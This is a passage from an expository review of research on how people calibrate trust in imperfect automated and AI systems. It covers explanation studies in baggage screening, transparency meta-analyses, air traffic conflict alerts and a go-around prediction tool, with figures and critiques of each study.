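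Another difference may be what the comparison group knew. At Fribourg, both groups read that the system could be wrong, so the experiment tested the effect of knowing the cause separately from the effect of knowing that errors happen. The wording of a warning can matter even when it gives no cause. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Lacson and colleagues in which people relied less on a system described as right about 80% of the time than on one described as failing 20% of the time, although the two descriptions are equivalent.

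According to Chavaillaz and colleagues, participants in most of the other studies that found higher trust after an explanation only rated a system and never used it. Their ratings show how trustworthy a system sounds to people who haven't yet seen it fail, so these studies offer weaker support for Dzindolet and colleagues than they seem to.

The most plausible reading is that an explanation can make people more forgiving of errors they have noticed, but that reading a few sentences in advance may not be enough. Neither experiment varied feedback and explanation together, so this is still a guess. Chavaillaz and colleagues recommend testing longer, interactive training that shows people examples of wrongly marked objects, and repeating the test with professional screeners.

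### Explaining each output of an AI system

Designers can also use explainable AI methods, which show what an individual output was based on. A user who sees that the AI reported a gun because of an umbrella handle can work out what went wrong, although these methods don't state why the system errs in general.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, tested two kinds of explanation on 280 US adults recruited online. Participants checked X-ray images of 39 bags for prohibited items with help from an AI described to them as 84.7% accurate. The AI was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next 3 and right about the last 24. Each participant saw either three false alarms or three misses, on images easy enough for most people to notice the error. After saying whether they agreed with the AI, participants could open the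 bag to check for a prohibited item, which meant a ten-second wait. They earned \$0.15 for each correct answer.

Some participants saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that contributed most to the AI's detection. Others saw "similar instances", two images from the AI's training data showing the same type of item it had reported. A control group saw no explanation.

Among the 121 people who saw an explanation for every bag or for none, the odds of agreeing with the AI were about 1.7 times as high with similar instances as with no explanation. Saliency maps made no clear difference to agreement. Neither kind of explanation changed how accurate people's decisions were, how often they opened bags or how they answered any of the twelve questions about trust. Accuracy had little room to improve, since people in a pilot study were 91% accurate without AI.

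Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation among the 232 people who had viewed explanations both before and after the errors. During the three errors, people shown similar instances agreed with the AI more often than people shown saliency maps, and their odds of a correct decision were about a quarter as high. On the other 36 bags, the two groups were about equally accurate. A saliency map can reveal that the AI's answer was based on the wrong part of the image, but similar instances, such as two pictures of real knives, support a knife alert whether or not the bag contains a knife. Wang and colleagues note that earlier experiments in which similar instances helped had included examples from several categories, which let people compare the AI's answer with the alternatives.

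This result favours saliency maps over similar instances, but it doesn't show that saliency maps are better than no explanation. In the comparison that included the control group, saliency maps didn't measurably improve accuracy.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the type of error, because only false alarms came with pictures. After a miss, participants read a sentence saying that the AI had found nothing that looked like a prohibited item, which they could already tell from its answer. People who had experienced misses later agreed with the AI slightly more often than people who had experienced false alarms, and they rated it as less harmful and as having more integrity. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pictures made the AI's flaws more obvious. If so, explaining errors lowered trust, the opposite of what happened with the camouflaged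 soldier. But people may have disliked false alarms more than misses regardless of the pictures.

The experiment also provides little evidence on whether explanations restore lost trust, because participants seem to have lost very little. Agreement with the system fell sharply during the three errors, which Wang and colleagues call a "trust violation", but people who can see that an answer is wrong should reject it however much they trust the system in general. If participants had lost trust, they would have rejected more correct answers afterwards, but they accepted those about as often as before the errors. Most of their responses to the trust questionnaire were also more favourable at the end than at the start.

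People who saw explanations only when they asked for them rated the AI as more dependable, and reported more trust and confidence in it, than people who saw an explanation for every bag. They were no more accurate and no more likely to agree with the AI, so choosing the display with the higher trust ratings would not have improved performance. Wang and colleagues suspect that constant explanations were tiring or drew attention to the AI's flaws. The comparison slightly favours explanations on request, because it left out 8 of the 79 people in that group who did not view explanations both before and after the errors.

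### When people agree with wrong answers

*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) had already found that example-based explanations made errors look more acceptable. In two experiments, 349 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland judged whether a program had read handwritten digits correctly. Those who were shown the three training images that best matched the digit rated the program's wrong readings as slightly more correct, with averages of 1.82 instead of 1.62 out of 5 in one experiment and 1.40 instead of 1.24 in the other. The images did not change ratings of correct readings.

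The examples didn't raise trust in the program as a whole. That trust fell as the error rate rose above about 4%. Participants rated the errors as wrong even though they were understandable, such as a 6 that looked like a 0. Ford and colleagues conclude that explanations can make a single error more acceptable but don't make up for a poor overall record. This is a narrower effect than Dzindolet and colleagues found, perhaps because people who can read the digits themselves don't need to guess how good the program is.

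An explanation that merely persuades people can still seem to improve their decisions if the AI is usually right. Suppose it raises agreement by an amount a, equally for correct and wrong answers, in a task with two possible answers. If the AI is right a share r of the time, people's accuracy changes by

$$a\,r - a\,(1-r) = a\,(2r-1)$$

If an AI is right in 36 of 39 cases, a 10-point rise in agreement with it raises people's accuracy by 8.5 points, even though they are no better at recognising its errors. If the AI is right half of the time, the same rise leaves accuracy unchanged. If only 16% of alerts are true, it lowers the share of correct judgements by 6.8 points, although answering the alerts may still be the better choice under the cost-loss rule.

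*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by using an AI that was right exactly half the time. In March 2025, 200 people recruited online judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than \$15,000. The AI was originally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to produce enough errors. About half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. Participants did not learn during the experiment whether their answers were right.

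After seeing the AI's answer, each person changed a correct judgement to a wrong one 1.0 times on average, and a wrong judgement to a correct one 0.6 times, so the AI's advice made people slightly worse at the task.

Matschak and colleagues also found that people who thought the AI's reasoning was clearer considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both opinions went with more changes from right to wrong. Among people who rated the AI's competence and responsibility similarly, those who found its reasoning clearer made fewer such changes. The harmful influence through those two opinions was larger, so greater clarity went with more harmful changes overall. The researchers conclude that an explanation can help people examine an answer but also make them more willing to leave the decision to the AI.

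This is a plausible account of how explanations could cause overtrust, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experimenters randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not who found the AI clear, competent or responsible, and someone who likes AI in general might rate it highly on all three. The explanations raised perceived clarity only modestly and had almost no relation to trust. Matschak and colleagues' correlations imply that, over twelve judgements, people who saw explanations made about 0.3 more harmful changes than people who didn't, and less than 0.1 more helpful ones. With 200 participants, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

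A rise in agreement or trust is therefore a poor measure of success unless the experimenter also checks what happens when the AI is wrong. Peters and Scharlau, psychologists at Paderborn University in Germany, argue that because AI models can err, researchers should study people's ability to distrust wrong classifications as much as they study ways to increase trust.

### Do explanations help people tell good systems from bad ones?

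Experimenters can test calibration more directly by varying both the system's reliability and how much people learn about how it works. If explanations improve calibration, the difference in trust between good and poor systems should more closely match the difference in their reliability. Short summarises several experiments of this kind on "transparency", a broad term for explanations of how a system works, displays of its confidence and access to the raw data behind its output.

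Experiments conflict on whether transparency changes how much a system's reliability affects trust. Hussein and colleagues (2020) and Wright and colleagues (2020) found that transparency had about the same effect on trust whatever the system's reliability. Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017) found that, in a simulated coffee factory, transparency widened the gap in trust between more and less reliable systems. But Gegoff and colleagues (2024) found that, in simulated missions with uncrewed vehicles, greater transparency narrowed the gap in trust between a system that was right 65% of the time and one that was right 90%.

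In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, transparency made people's trust less sensitive to a real difference in reliability. But it also made people more accurate when they used the less reliable system, and less likely to reject that system's good advice. Both findings make sense if the extra information helped people catch individual errors. A system that is wrong 35% of the time is safer to use if its errors are easy to recognise, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. Comparing trust only with the system's error rate would count all of the extra trust as overtrust.

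Short also reports a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) that pooled experiments on transparency and separated routine operation from automation failures. The numbers are effect sizes, and those further from zero indicate stronger effects.

| Effect of greater transparency on | Routine operation | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 |
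| Error rate | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Greater transparency reduced errors both in routine operation and when the automation failed, which is more encouraging than the results for baggage screening and car prices. But during failures, transparency reduced errors by less than half as much as in routine operation, while its effects on trust and dependence were larger. Extra dependence is most dangerous when the automation fails. The averages combine many kinds of information, so they don't show that explaining why a system errs would work as well as, for example, displaying its confidence in each output.

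The extra information may be useful only for some kinds of error. In two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, Short asked people to decide whether to close a school because of snow, using an automated forecast that was right 70% or 90% of the time. Some of them also saw the raw data behind the forecast. Trust was high throughout, and more reliable forecasts increased trust, dependence and accuracy. The raw data tended to help most when the forecast was less reliable, but Short describes this only as a trend.

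In one experiment, the forecasts were wrong because the algorithm had miscalculated. The raw data disagreed with the forecast, so an attentive participant could catch the error. In the other, the forecasts were wrong because snowfall is hard to predict. The raw data agreed with the forecast even when both were misleading, so participants could not have caught the error in time by checking the data.

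## Knowing why an error occurs and being able to avoid it

Short's participants could not have identified which forecasts to reject just by knowing that snowfall is hard to predict. An explanation of why errors happen gives operators the cause, but it may or may not enable them to recognise a case in which an error is likely, check or work around it in time, or change the system.

### An alert for an aircraft about to level off

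Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute and the controller has cleared it to 29,000 feet. Another aircraft is flying level at 30,000 feet, and the two will be within 5 miles of each other for the next few minutes. The climbing aircraft should stop 1,000 feet below the other, which is enough separation. However, a conflict alert that projects straight lines extends the climb past 29,000 feet. If it projects 60 seconds ahead, it activates as the aircraft passes 27,000 feet, 90 seconds before the projected climb would reach the other aircraft's altitude.

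A controller who has learned that the software projects flight paths as straight lines knows the cause of this false alarm. To recognise it when the label starts blinking, the controller must also know that this aircraft is cleared only to 29,000 feet. The controller usually does know, having issued the clearance, which the software doesn't use. For many other causes of error, the operator has no such extra information. A screener who learns that a scanner confuses harmless objects with weapons still has to work out whether the object in the red frame is a weapon.

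An alert during a level-off is probably false, but the controller can't be certain because crews sometimes fail to fly at their cleared level. SKYbrary's *Level Bust* defines this error as a level bust whether or not the aircraft loses separation. The controller can check by calling the crew or, on some displays, by looking at the altitude selected in the cockpit. In the example, 90 seconds leaves time for this, but a later alert might not. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-TCAP Validation report for new possible altitude capture laws* describes the same problem with TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. Controllers and crews often regard its instructions during level-offs as unwanted, but the aircraft are closing so fast that if one does overshoot its level, only a few seconds remain before a possible collision.

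The controller can't change how the software projects a climb, but engineers can, for example by including the cleared level that the controller has entered. EUROCONTROL warns that the system would then alert to a level bust only once it had occurred, whereas straight-line projection gives advance warning of every bust that would cause a conflict. In the example, the alert would come as the aircraft passed 29,000 feet, 30 seconds before it reached the other aircraft's level instead of 90. Since a controller and crew need 20 seconds or more to respond, removing the false alarm would leave almost no spare time in the rare case when the alert was true.

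Engineers can avoid much of this problem by having the alert system use the altitude selected in the cockpit. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that, in its tests, such a system reduced nuisance alerts while maintaining the rate of relevant ones. The system can also reveal a misheard instruction before the aircraft starts to climb.

After such an upgrade, the controller's old knowledge could become dangerous. An alert for an aircraft that should be levelling off would no longer be routine, and might mean that the crew had selected the wrong altitude. A controller who still assumed it was a false alarm would dismiss the alerts that the upgrade was meant to provide. EUROCONTROL recommends repeating the training after any significant change to the system.

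### Why misses are harder to foresee

In the earlier example of 10,000 monitored situations, a controller who can recognise a level-off can separate the level-off alerts, of which 1% are true, from the other alerts, of which 48% are true. The true level-off alerts would be level busts, so the controller should still check the level-offs, but can deal with the other alerts first.

Misses give the controller no alerts to sort. The same system was silent 9,410 times, and there was a real conflict in 5 of those cases. Suppose sudden turns caused 4 of the 5 misses. A controller who knows this has no particular moment to apply it, because the display shows nothing when the system misses a conflict.

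The knowledge becomes useful if the controller can tell in advance where sudden turns are likely. Suppose 500 of the silent cases, including the 4 misses, occurred in an area where aircraft often turn sharply. Then 1 in 125 silent cases there would be a missed conflict, compared with 1 in 8,910 elsewhere. If missing a conflict is 1,000 times as bad as making a check, the controller should keep checking that area and rely on silence everywhere else. The controller would have to make 500 checks to find 4 conflicts, and remember to make each check without a prompt.

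| | False alarm for a level-off | Miss after a sudden turn |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The software projects a straight climb | The software projects a straight path |
| Recognition | The alert prompts the controller to compare the climb with the clearance | The controller must already be watching aircraft that are likely to turn |
| Check in time | Look at the selected altitude or call the crew | Possible only if the controller notices the turn |
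| Change to the system | Use the altitude selected in the cockpit | Use data on how fast the aircraft is turning |

Some misses are easier to foresee because they depend on location or the type of aircraft. A conflict alert may not cover every part of the airspace or every flight. EUROCONTROL's training list includes where the alert is active, which aircraft it covers and how its performance varies between areas. A controller who knows these limits can avoid taking the absence of an alert as evidence that there is no conflict where those limits apply.

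EUROCONTROL's suggested performance targets also allow a much higher rate of unwanted alerts when controllers can make sense of them. Ideally, the system should alert in no more than 30% of encounters where an alert is unnecessary but predictable or understandable to the controller, compared with 1% of encounters where an alert would be distracting or unhelpful. Predictability may not be the only reason for this difference, since the distracting alerts concern situations with little threat of a conflict. The targets also allow a low positive predictive value, as up to 75% of the encounters that set off an alert can be ones that didn't need it, though EUROCONTROL would prefer no more than 50%.

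### Forewarning people of particular failures

People can often compensate for a fault that behaves the same way every time. When Muir and Moray studied operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant in the 1990s, a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large constant one, according to Lee and See's review. An operator can set a pump lower if it always delivers 20% too much, but no single setting will work if the error keeps changing.

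Muir and Moray also found that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. Operators who have learned to live with a constant fault may therefore be slow to notice if it changes. It is less clear when predictability starts to matter. Muir and Moray concluded that trust depends first on faith, then on dependability and later on predictability. But *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), which repeated the experiment with undergraduates, found that faith was not the best predictor of trust.

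In 2013 Beggiato and Krems tested the effect of forewarning drivers about problems with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and distance from the car ahead but can't handle every situation. Fifty-one people drove the same 56-kilometre simulated route three times over six weeks, all with the same system. Beforehand, one group read a correct description of it, another read an idealised description that left out its problems, and the rest read about additional problems that never occurred.

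Trust rose steadily among people who had read the correct description. Among those who encountered problems their description had left out, trust fell and did not recover. People who had read about non-existent problems started with less trust but gained it as they drove. Since everyone used the same cruise control, the differences must have come from the descriptions. This is good evidence that failures damage trust less when people expect them. However, the experiment compared the correct description with misleading ones, so it can't show how much forewarning helps people who would otherwise have read nothing.

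Problems that people had read about but never experienced also tended to fade from their understanding of the system. This is harmless if the problem doesn't exist, but a driver who hasn't yet encountered a rare miss can't distinguish it from a problem that doesn't exist. The effect of forewarning may therefore fade soonest for the errors that drivers are least likely to learn about from experience. Forewarning also helped in driving-simulator experiments that Kraus and colleagues reported in 2020, where information about an automated car's limits prevented a temporary drop in trust.

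A 2004 study by Bagheri and Jamieson had less success. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel while an automated system corrected abnormal gauge readings. The experimenters told them that the system's reliability depended on context, describing it as "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, report that this information had no apparent benefit for trust or performance compared with an earlier study that didn't provide it. Comparing separate studies gives only weak evidence. The percentages were hit rates, so participants learned that the system might miss nearly half of the abnormal readings, but not which ones.

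People can learn to recognise an AI's errors without having them described if the errors follow a simple rule. In a 2019 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people recruited online decided whether to accept an AI's advice about objects on a simulated assembly line. They did better when a few features of the object identified the cases in which the AI erred, and when the AI always erred in those cases rather than occasionally. Level-off alerts come close to meeting both conditions, because one fact about the flight identifies them and nearly all of them are false.

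Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran experiments with 225 participants, using fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. Some participants read descriptions of how well the AI performed on particular kinds of case. These descriptions could improve participants' accuracy by helping them identify the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate. The descriptions didn't explain why the AI failed, so knowing where errors are likely can improve decisions even when the cause is unknown.

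### Which figures help

Designers who can't say when a system will err can still tell operators how often it errs. Du and colleagues tested which figures are most useful. Sixty students at the University of Michigan used a joystick to keep a simulated swarm of drones level while looking for threats in the drones' photographs. They could see the display for only one task at a time. An automated detector sounded an alert when it found a threat. Threats were present in 30% of trials. Each student completed 50 trials with a poorer detector and 50 with a better one.

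The experimenters told one group how often the detector was right overall (74% or 90%). They told another group the detector's positive and negative predictive values (54% and 92%, or 78% and 97%). They told the remaining students its hit rate and correct-rejection rate, the share of non-events for which it gave no alert (87% and 69%, or 93% and 89%).

| Figures the students received | Silences accepted without checking (poorer / better detector) | Total score out of 15 (poorer / better detector) |
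|---|---|---|
| Overall share correct | 47% / 80% | 10.6 / 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 84% / 91% | 11.0 / 12.2 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% / 60% | 9.9 / 11.4 |

Students given the hit and correct-rejection rates checked most often when there was no alert, and had the lowest total scores. To work out how likely the absence of an alert was to be correct, they also needed the base rate, which nobody had told them. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so those ratings alone would have suggested that the choice of figures made no difference.

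Du and colleagues regard the negative predictive value as the ideal level of reliance, so an operator should accept 92 of 100 silences if 92 are correct. But a student who can't tell which 8 silences hide a threat has no basis for choosing which 8 to check. Under the cost-loss rule, the student should check either every silence or none, depending on the cost of a check. Schuler uses the term "probability matching" for the habit of matching one's behaviour to a system's accuracy, and notes that it often worsens detection. The total scores are therefore better evidence than the closeness of 84% to 92%, and they were not statistically significantly higher with predictive values than with the overall share correct.

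The experiment also had no group without figures. Schuler later added such a group, with 26 participants in each condition, and found that people who received likelihood information adapted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who had to learn from feedback. Figures may matter less as people gain experience. Schuler cites a 2016 experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which incorrect statements about a 75%-reliable aid did not affect compliance or reliance over two to four days of use.

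How designers present the figures also matters. In a 1998 study that Schuler describes, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians to work out predictive values for four diagnostic problems. The physicians got 10% right when the information was given as probabilities and 46% right when it was given as counts of patients. But a predictive value is only an average, so even an operator who fully understands that 54% of alerts are true can't use that figure to tell which ones are.

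### Alarms that show how certain they are

A graded alarm separates strong warnings from weak ones, which gives operators some information about the individual case. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) compared graded alarms with ordinary ones in a simulated subway security check. The participants were 18 graduate students at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Six were assigned to each of three levels of reliability (70%, 80% and 90%), and Zhou told them the level beforehand. The ordinary alarm displayed "Danger" or "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images the system was less certain about.

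At 90% reliability, students were less able to tell dangerous bags from safe ones with the graded alarm than with the ordinary one. Their sensitivity (d′) with the graded alarm averaged 1.87, against 2.56 for the system alone, so they would have done better by copying its advice. With the ordinary alarm, they did about 11% better than the system. At 70% and 80% reliability, the two alarms did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that the graded alarm helped at lower reliability.

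Students could have reproduced the ordinary alarm's messages from the graded alarm by treating "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe", so a lack of information can't explain this result. Under Zhou's settings, at 90% reliability, 89% of the graded alarm's "Danger" messages and 43% of its "Warning" messages were true. The ordinary alarm combined both into a single message that was true 79% of the time. Perhaps the uncertain messages, which accompanied only 16 of every 100 images at this reliability level, made students doubt the system's confident answers too. With six students in the group, a few people with unusual habits could also have produced much of the difference.

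Older experiments found limited benefits as well. Schuler describes one by Sorkin and colleagues (1988), in which six students completed about 8,000 trials. A graded alarm improved their performance only when their other task was difficult. In an experiment by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), markings that showed how likely each sonar signal was to be a target affected where people looked but did not make them better at telling targets from noise. Graded alarms may help operators divide their attention more than they help them judge a particular case.

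Precise percentages could be difficult for controllers to use. Humm and Abate held eleven workshops in 2021 and 2022 on a tool that predicts when a landing aircraft will abandon its approach. They question what 80% on a display would mean to a controller compared with 85% or 99%. EUROCONTROL suggests showing the time left before a conflict, or just high and low severity. A controller can use either one to decide which alert to deal with first, but an urgent alert can still be false.

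### Checking the output and controlling the system

Operators who can easily check an alert, as some of Manzey and colleagues' participants could, have less need to foresee its errors. *Perfection Not Required?* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar view from interviews with 11 software engineers at IBM, who were shown an AI that translated code from one programming language to another. Its first suggestion had been correct in only 35% of its developers' tests. The engineers were still willing to consider using it, because they would review and test its code as they would a colleague's. Weisz and colleagues describe this as acceptance through verification, not understanding. However, engineers can test code before they release it, whereas a controller may have less than a minute to check an alert.

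People also seem to value having some control over an imperfect system, even if it is slight. In 2018 Dietvorst and colleagues published experiments in which people chose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model that they knew to be imperfect. In one, participants predicted students' scores on a standardised test, and many more chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts. How much they could adjust them made little difference.

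Being more willing to use the model improved the forecasts of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants because the model was more accurate than they were. With a poor model, the same offer of control could have made their forecasts worse. Control can therefore increase acceptance of a system whether or not it is accurate, as the explanation did in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had time to consider each forecast, and adjusting a forecast by a few points has no obvious equivalent for an alert that an operator must either answer or ignore.

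Weisz and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by Kocielnik and colleagues of an AI that detected meeting requests in emails. The experimenters set the AI to avoid either false positives or false negatives, and both versions were right only half of the time. People who expected fewer false positives thought it less accurate, and accepted it less readily, than people who expected fewer false negatives. Participants apparently preferred false alarms to misses, perhaps because ignoring a wrongly marked email takes a second, while overlooking a request could mean missing the meeting.

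This result supports setting the threshold according to how much harm each type of error causes. It doesn't necessarily support letting operators set the threshold themselves. They notice false alarms more than misses, so they may raise it too far, much as officials did when they restricted the altitude warning at Guam.

Even specialists need a long time to adjust a system well. A SESAR test used recorded traffic from the airspace around Lyon to compare a new conflict alert, tuned over several weeks, with one that had been in use for years. Undesirable alerts made up 29% of the new system's alerts and 21% of the established one's, with safety maintained. An operator who can request changes may therefore have to work with the existing errors for a long time.

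### Does foresight matter more than the cause?

Operators who can recognise the level-offs that set off alerts can respond differently to those alerts, even without knowing why level-offs cause them. Knowing the cause shouldn't help operators decide whether to answer an individual alert unless they can also recognise the level-offs.

The experiments are consistent with this argument. Cabrera and colleagues improved people's decisions by telling them where an AI fails, whereas Chavaillaz and colleagues told students why a scanner errs and found no improvement in detection. In an experiment by Ehrlich and colleagues, cited by Weisz and colleagues, people were more likely to accept a poor recommendation when it came with a good reason.

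However, these experiments differ in their tasks, their systems and how much information people received, and none of them varies knowledge of an error's cause separately from the ability to foresee it. The two are also hard to separate in practice, since a driver who reads that a sensor fails in heavy rain learns both why the system fails and when. Both may therefore have contributed to Beggiato and Krems's result.

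Knowing why a system errs also helps operators predict errors in situations that a list of known cases leaves out. A controller who knows that the software projects straight lines can predict false alarms both when an aircraft levels off and when it is about to turn away from another. Someone who has learned only that level-offs produce false alarms has no reason to expect one before a turn. Knowing the cause also helps engineers find a remedy and helps controllers work out which of their expectations will no longer hold after an upgrade.

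An experiment could settle the question by dividing controllers into four groups. One group would learn that the alert projects flight paths as straight lines, another would see a mark on every alert that involves a level-off, a third would get both, and a fourth would get neither. If controllers mainly need to know when an error is likely, those who see the mark should respond faster to unmarked alerts and take more time over marked ones, whether or not they know the cause. If knowing the cause is enough, controllers who learn about straight-line projection should start to make the same distinction without the mark. If they report more trust but respond to every alert as before, the explanation will have changed their opinion of the system without helping them use it.

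## What operators say about alerts they have learned to work with

Operators who use the same tool every day learn when it tends to be wrong, often without anyone explaining it to them. Researchers who observe and interview them learn about habits that radar tracks and alarm logs don't record, such as deciding that a warning can wait. This evidence depends on what operators notice about their own work and are willing to report.

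### Weeding out spurious warnings

For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also spoke with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college, in discussions that averaged an hour.

One of the controllers' tools warns of possible losses of separation between aircraft within a set period. One controller said it could overload you with potential conflicts for an aircraft you wanted to climb, and at least half were never conflicts, so controllers had to "get good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another said 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but it had caught them out in certain situations, where they now watched it more closely.

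The two estimates can both be right, since the first concerns warnings about climbing aircraft and the second covers everything the tool does. A single trust score would hide this difference. Procter and Rouncefield compare trust to a contour map. A controller might trust a tool for aircraft in level flight but doubt it for aircraft about to climb, and the contours shift as the controller gains experience. This is close to what Lee and See call specificity, but Procter and Rouncefield are interested in how controllers acquire it.

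Controllers learn much of this from one another. They work in teams called watches, whose members share a shift pattern. One controller described noticing which functions colleagues used or avoided and talking about why. Such talk could be especially useful for misses, which each controller may rarely encounter. But a watch can pass on a mistaken rule as easily as a correct one. Another controller said that different watches use the same equipment differently, so a finding about trust in one watch may not hold in another.

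Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool need not be perfectly dependable to be useful, as long as controllers can recognise when to doubt it. The fieldwork doesn't establish that controllers can do this, because nobody compared the warnings they dismissed with what the aircraft then did. In the American records, more false alarms were not associated with poorer responses to true alerts. This is consistent with the controllers' account, but the records concern a different alerting system.

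The controllers mostly talk about where a tool goes wrong, not why. Procter and Rouncefield nevertheless want future AI tools to explain their behaviour, so that controllers can connect it with the circumstances in which it occurs. On this view, explanations are useful because they help people foresee errors.

### Two AI agents that show their reasons

The fieldwork is part of Project Bluebird, a British research programme that is also developing AI agents to propose instructions for aircraft, such as a new heading or altitude. In a follow-up study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched two of these agents manage simulated traffic and commented aloud. The paper doesn't report how many controllers took part.

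One agent, Hawk, follows rules and plans no further than its next instruction. The other, Falcon, plans for all the aircraft together. When an aircraft was selected, both displays highlighted the "relevant" traffic, meaning other aircraft that limited what the selected one could safely and efficiently do. Both displays also listed recent instructions, and Falcon's showed the planned paths as well.

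The highlighting helped controllers diagnose particular mistakes. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The faster aircraft was gaining by only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes, so the controllers judged Hawk too cautious. In another, they could see that Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation, but they couldn't work out why. Falcon showed more of its plan, and the controllers found it harder to interpret because there was so much information.

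Seeing an agent's reasons did not make controllers trust it if they thought it controlled traffic poorly. They often thought both agents fell short of good professional practice, and one described becoming more negative each time an agent failed to act early on a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues note that controllers may distrust even a transparent and safe agent if it doesn't control traffic as they would. Controllers also care about giving few instructions and avoiding delays, so such distrust doesn't imply that the agent is dangerous.

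This differs from the camouflaged-soldier experiments, in which an explanation raised trust in both good and bad aids. Unlike the students in those experiments, the controllers could look at a highlighted aircraft and judge whether it mattered. Explanations may therefore calibrate trust better when people know the task well enough to recognise a bad reason.

That is only a suggestion, because the study had no comparison group that watched the agents without the highlighting. It can't show whether or how the highlighting affected trust. The controllers only watched, so their comments don't show how often they would have accepted or overruled an agent's instruction during a shift.

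### Which warnings controllers wanted

SafeOPS, a European research project, asked air traffic controllers about a tool before a working version existed for the control tower. The tool would warn them when a landing aircraft was likely to abandon its approach and climb away, which is called a go-around. Go-arounds are routine, but one that begins just after another aircraft has taken off can bring the two close together. Humm and Abate interviewed nine controllers for four hours each about a simulated display.

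All nine thought background information, such as the weather or the stability of the approach, would be useful, but seven wanted to see it only on request and two wanted no extra text. When asked what the display lacked, two named the cause of the prediction, while four said reading a cause would take too long when time was critical.

*Integrated risk framework* (Abate and Humm, 2022) describes further workshops with five controllers in April and May 2022. Abate and Humm conclude that controllers want to know why the tool makes its predictions so that they can learn how it works and how far to rely on it, but that they may look at the reasons only after they have dealt with the traffic. An explanation read afterwards is closer to training than to part of an alert. Experiments that show a reason beside each output and measure the decision a few seconds later don't test this use of explanations.

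Abate and Humm suggest that if crews have been reporting strong crosswinds and the tool gives "wind" as the reason for predicting a go-around, controllers will be more willing to believe it. That makes sense if strong wind does make a go-around more likely. But a familiar reason could also make a wrong prediction more convincing, as pictures of real knives seem to have done for the baggage searchers in Wang and colleagues' study. The tool's past accuracy on windy days would be better evidence that the prediction is right.

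Most of the nine controllers disliked the idea of a changing percentage. Six preferred a simple warning that appears when the probability exceeds a fixed level, typically 90%. Seven said that how much they used the tool would depend on its reliability, and that they would want to be able to turn it off if its predictions were poor. One controller wrote in a later questionnaire that a false prediction "costs me time and capacity without any need".

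Missed go-arounds worried the controllers much less. All nine said that a miss would leave them where they are today, when every go-around comes as a surprise. A false prediction, however, may make them hold back a departure unnecessarily, so their preference for a high threshold is reasonable. This reasoning no longer holds if they come to depend on the tool and stop preparing for go-arounds it hasn't predicted.

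### What the tool could predict

The project's engineers describe the tool by its precision (positive predictive value) and recall (hit rate). According to Abate and Humm, the designers chose a precision of about 90%, accepting that the tool would catch only about 20% of go-arounds. Abate and Humm also attribute the low recall to an early model and sparse data, with aircraft positions arriving about every ten seconds and weather reports every 20 minutes.

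*Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* (Beller, Kurth and colleagues, 2022) reports results for predictions made at four distances from the runway, using data from nearly two years of approaches to two large European airports, including Munich.

| Distance from runway (nautical miles) | Munich: precision | Munich: recall | Other airport: precision | Other airport: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
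| 8 | 70% | 5% | 90% | 15% |
| 6 | 91% | 8% | 78% | 21% |
| 4 | 87% | 21% | 91% | 25% |
| 2 | 88% | 34% | 88% | 40% |

The tool caught more go-arounds as aircraft came closer, but later warnings left controllers less time to act. The nine controllers wanted the warning as early as possible, ideally at 8 to 10 miles, and agreed that 4 miles was close to the latest it would be useful. At 8 miles, the Munich version caught about one go-around in 20.

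The changes in precision with distance are less informative than they look because they rest on few predictions. Munich's percentages fit a test on 129 go-arounds, in which the tool would have made 10 predictions at 8 miles (7 correct) and 11 at 6 miles (10 correct). Two more correct predictions at 8 miles would have raised precision there from 70% to 90%.

A controller learns little from the absence of a warning. At Munich, 646 of 227,044 approaches ended in a go-around, or 1 in 351. In 10,000 approaches, the tool at 4 miles would predict about 7 go-arounds, 6 of them correctly, and miss about 22. An approach without a warning would therefore still end in a go-around about 1 time in 440. The tool's negative predictive value is 99.8%, but a controller who had no tool and always expected a landing would be right 99.7% of the time.

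A controller would thus have good reason to act on a warning, but the absence of one would be almost no reason to relax. Beller and colleagues stress that controllers must not treat the absence of a warning as a forecast of a landing, for example when deciding whether to let another aircraft take off. Abate and Humm expect this misuse to become a greater risk if the tool improves and catches more go-arounds. Controllers would then see fewer go-arounds without a warning and could more easily forget that the tool can miss one.

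### False predictions in simulated traffic

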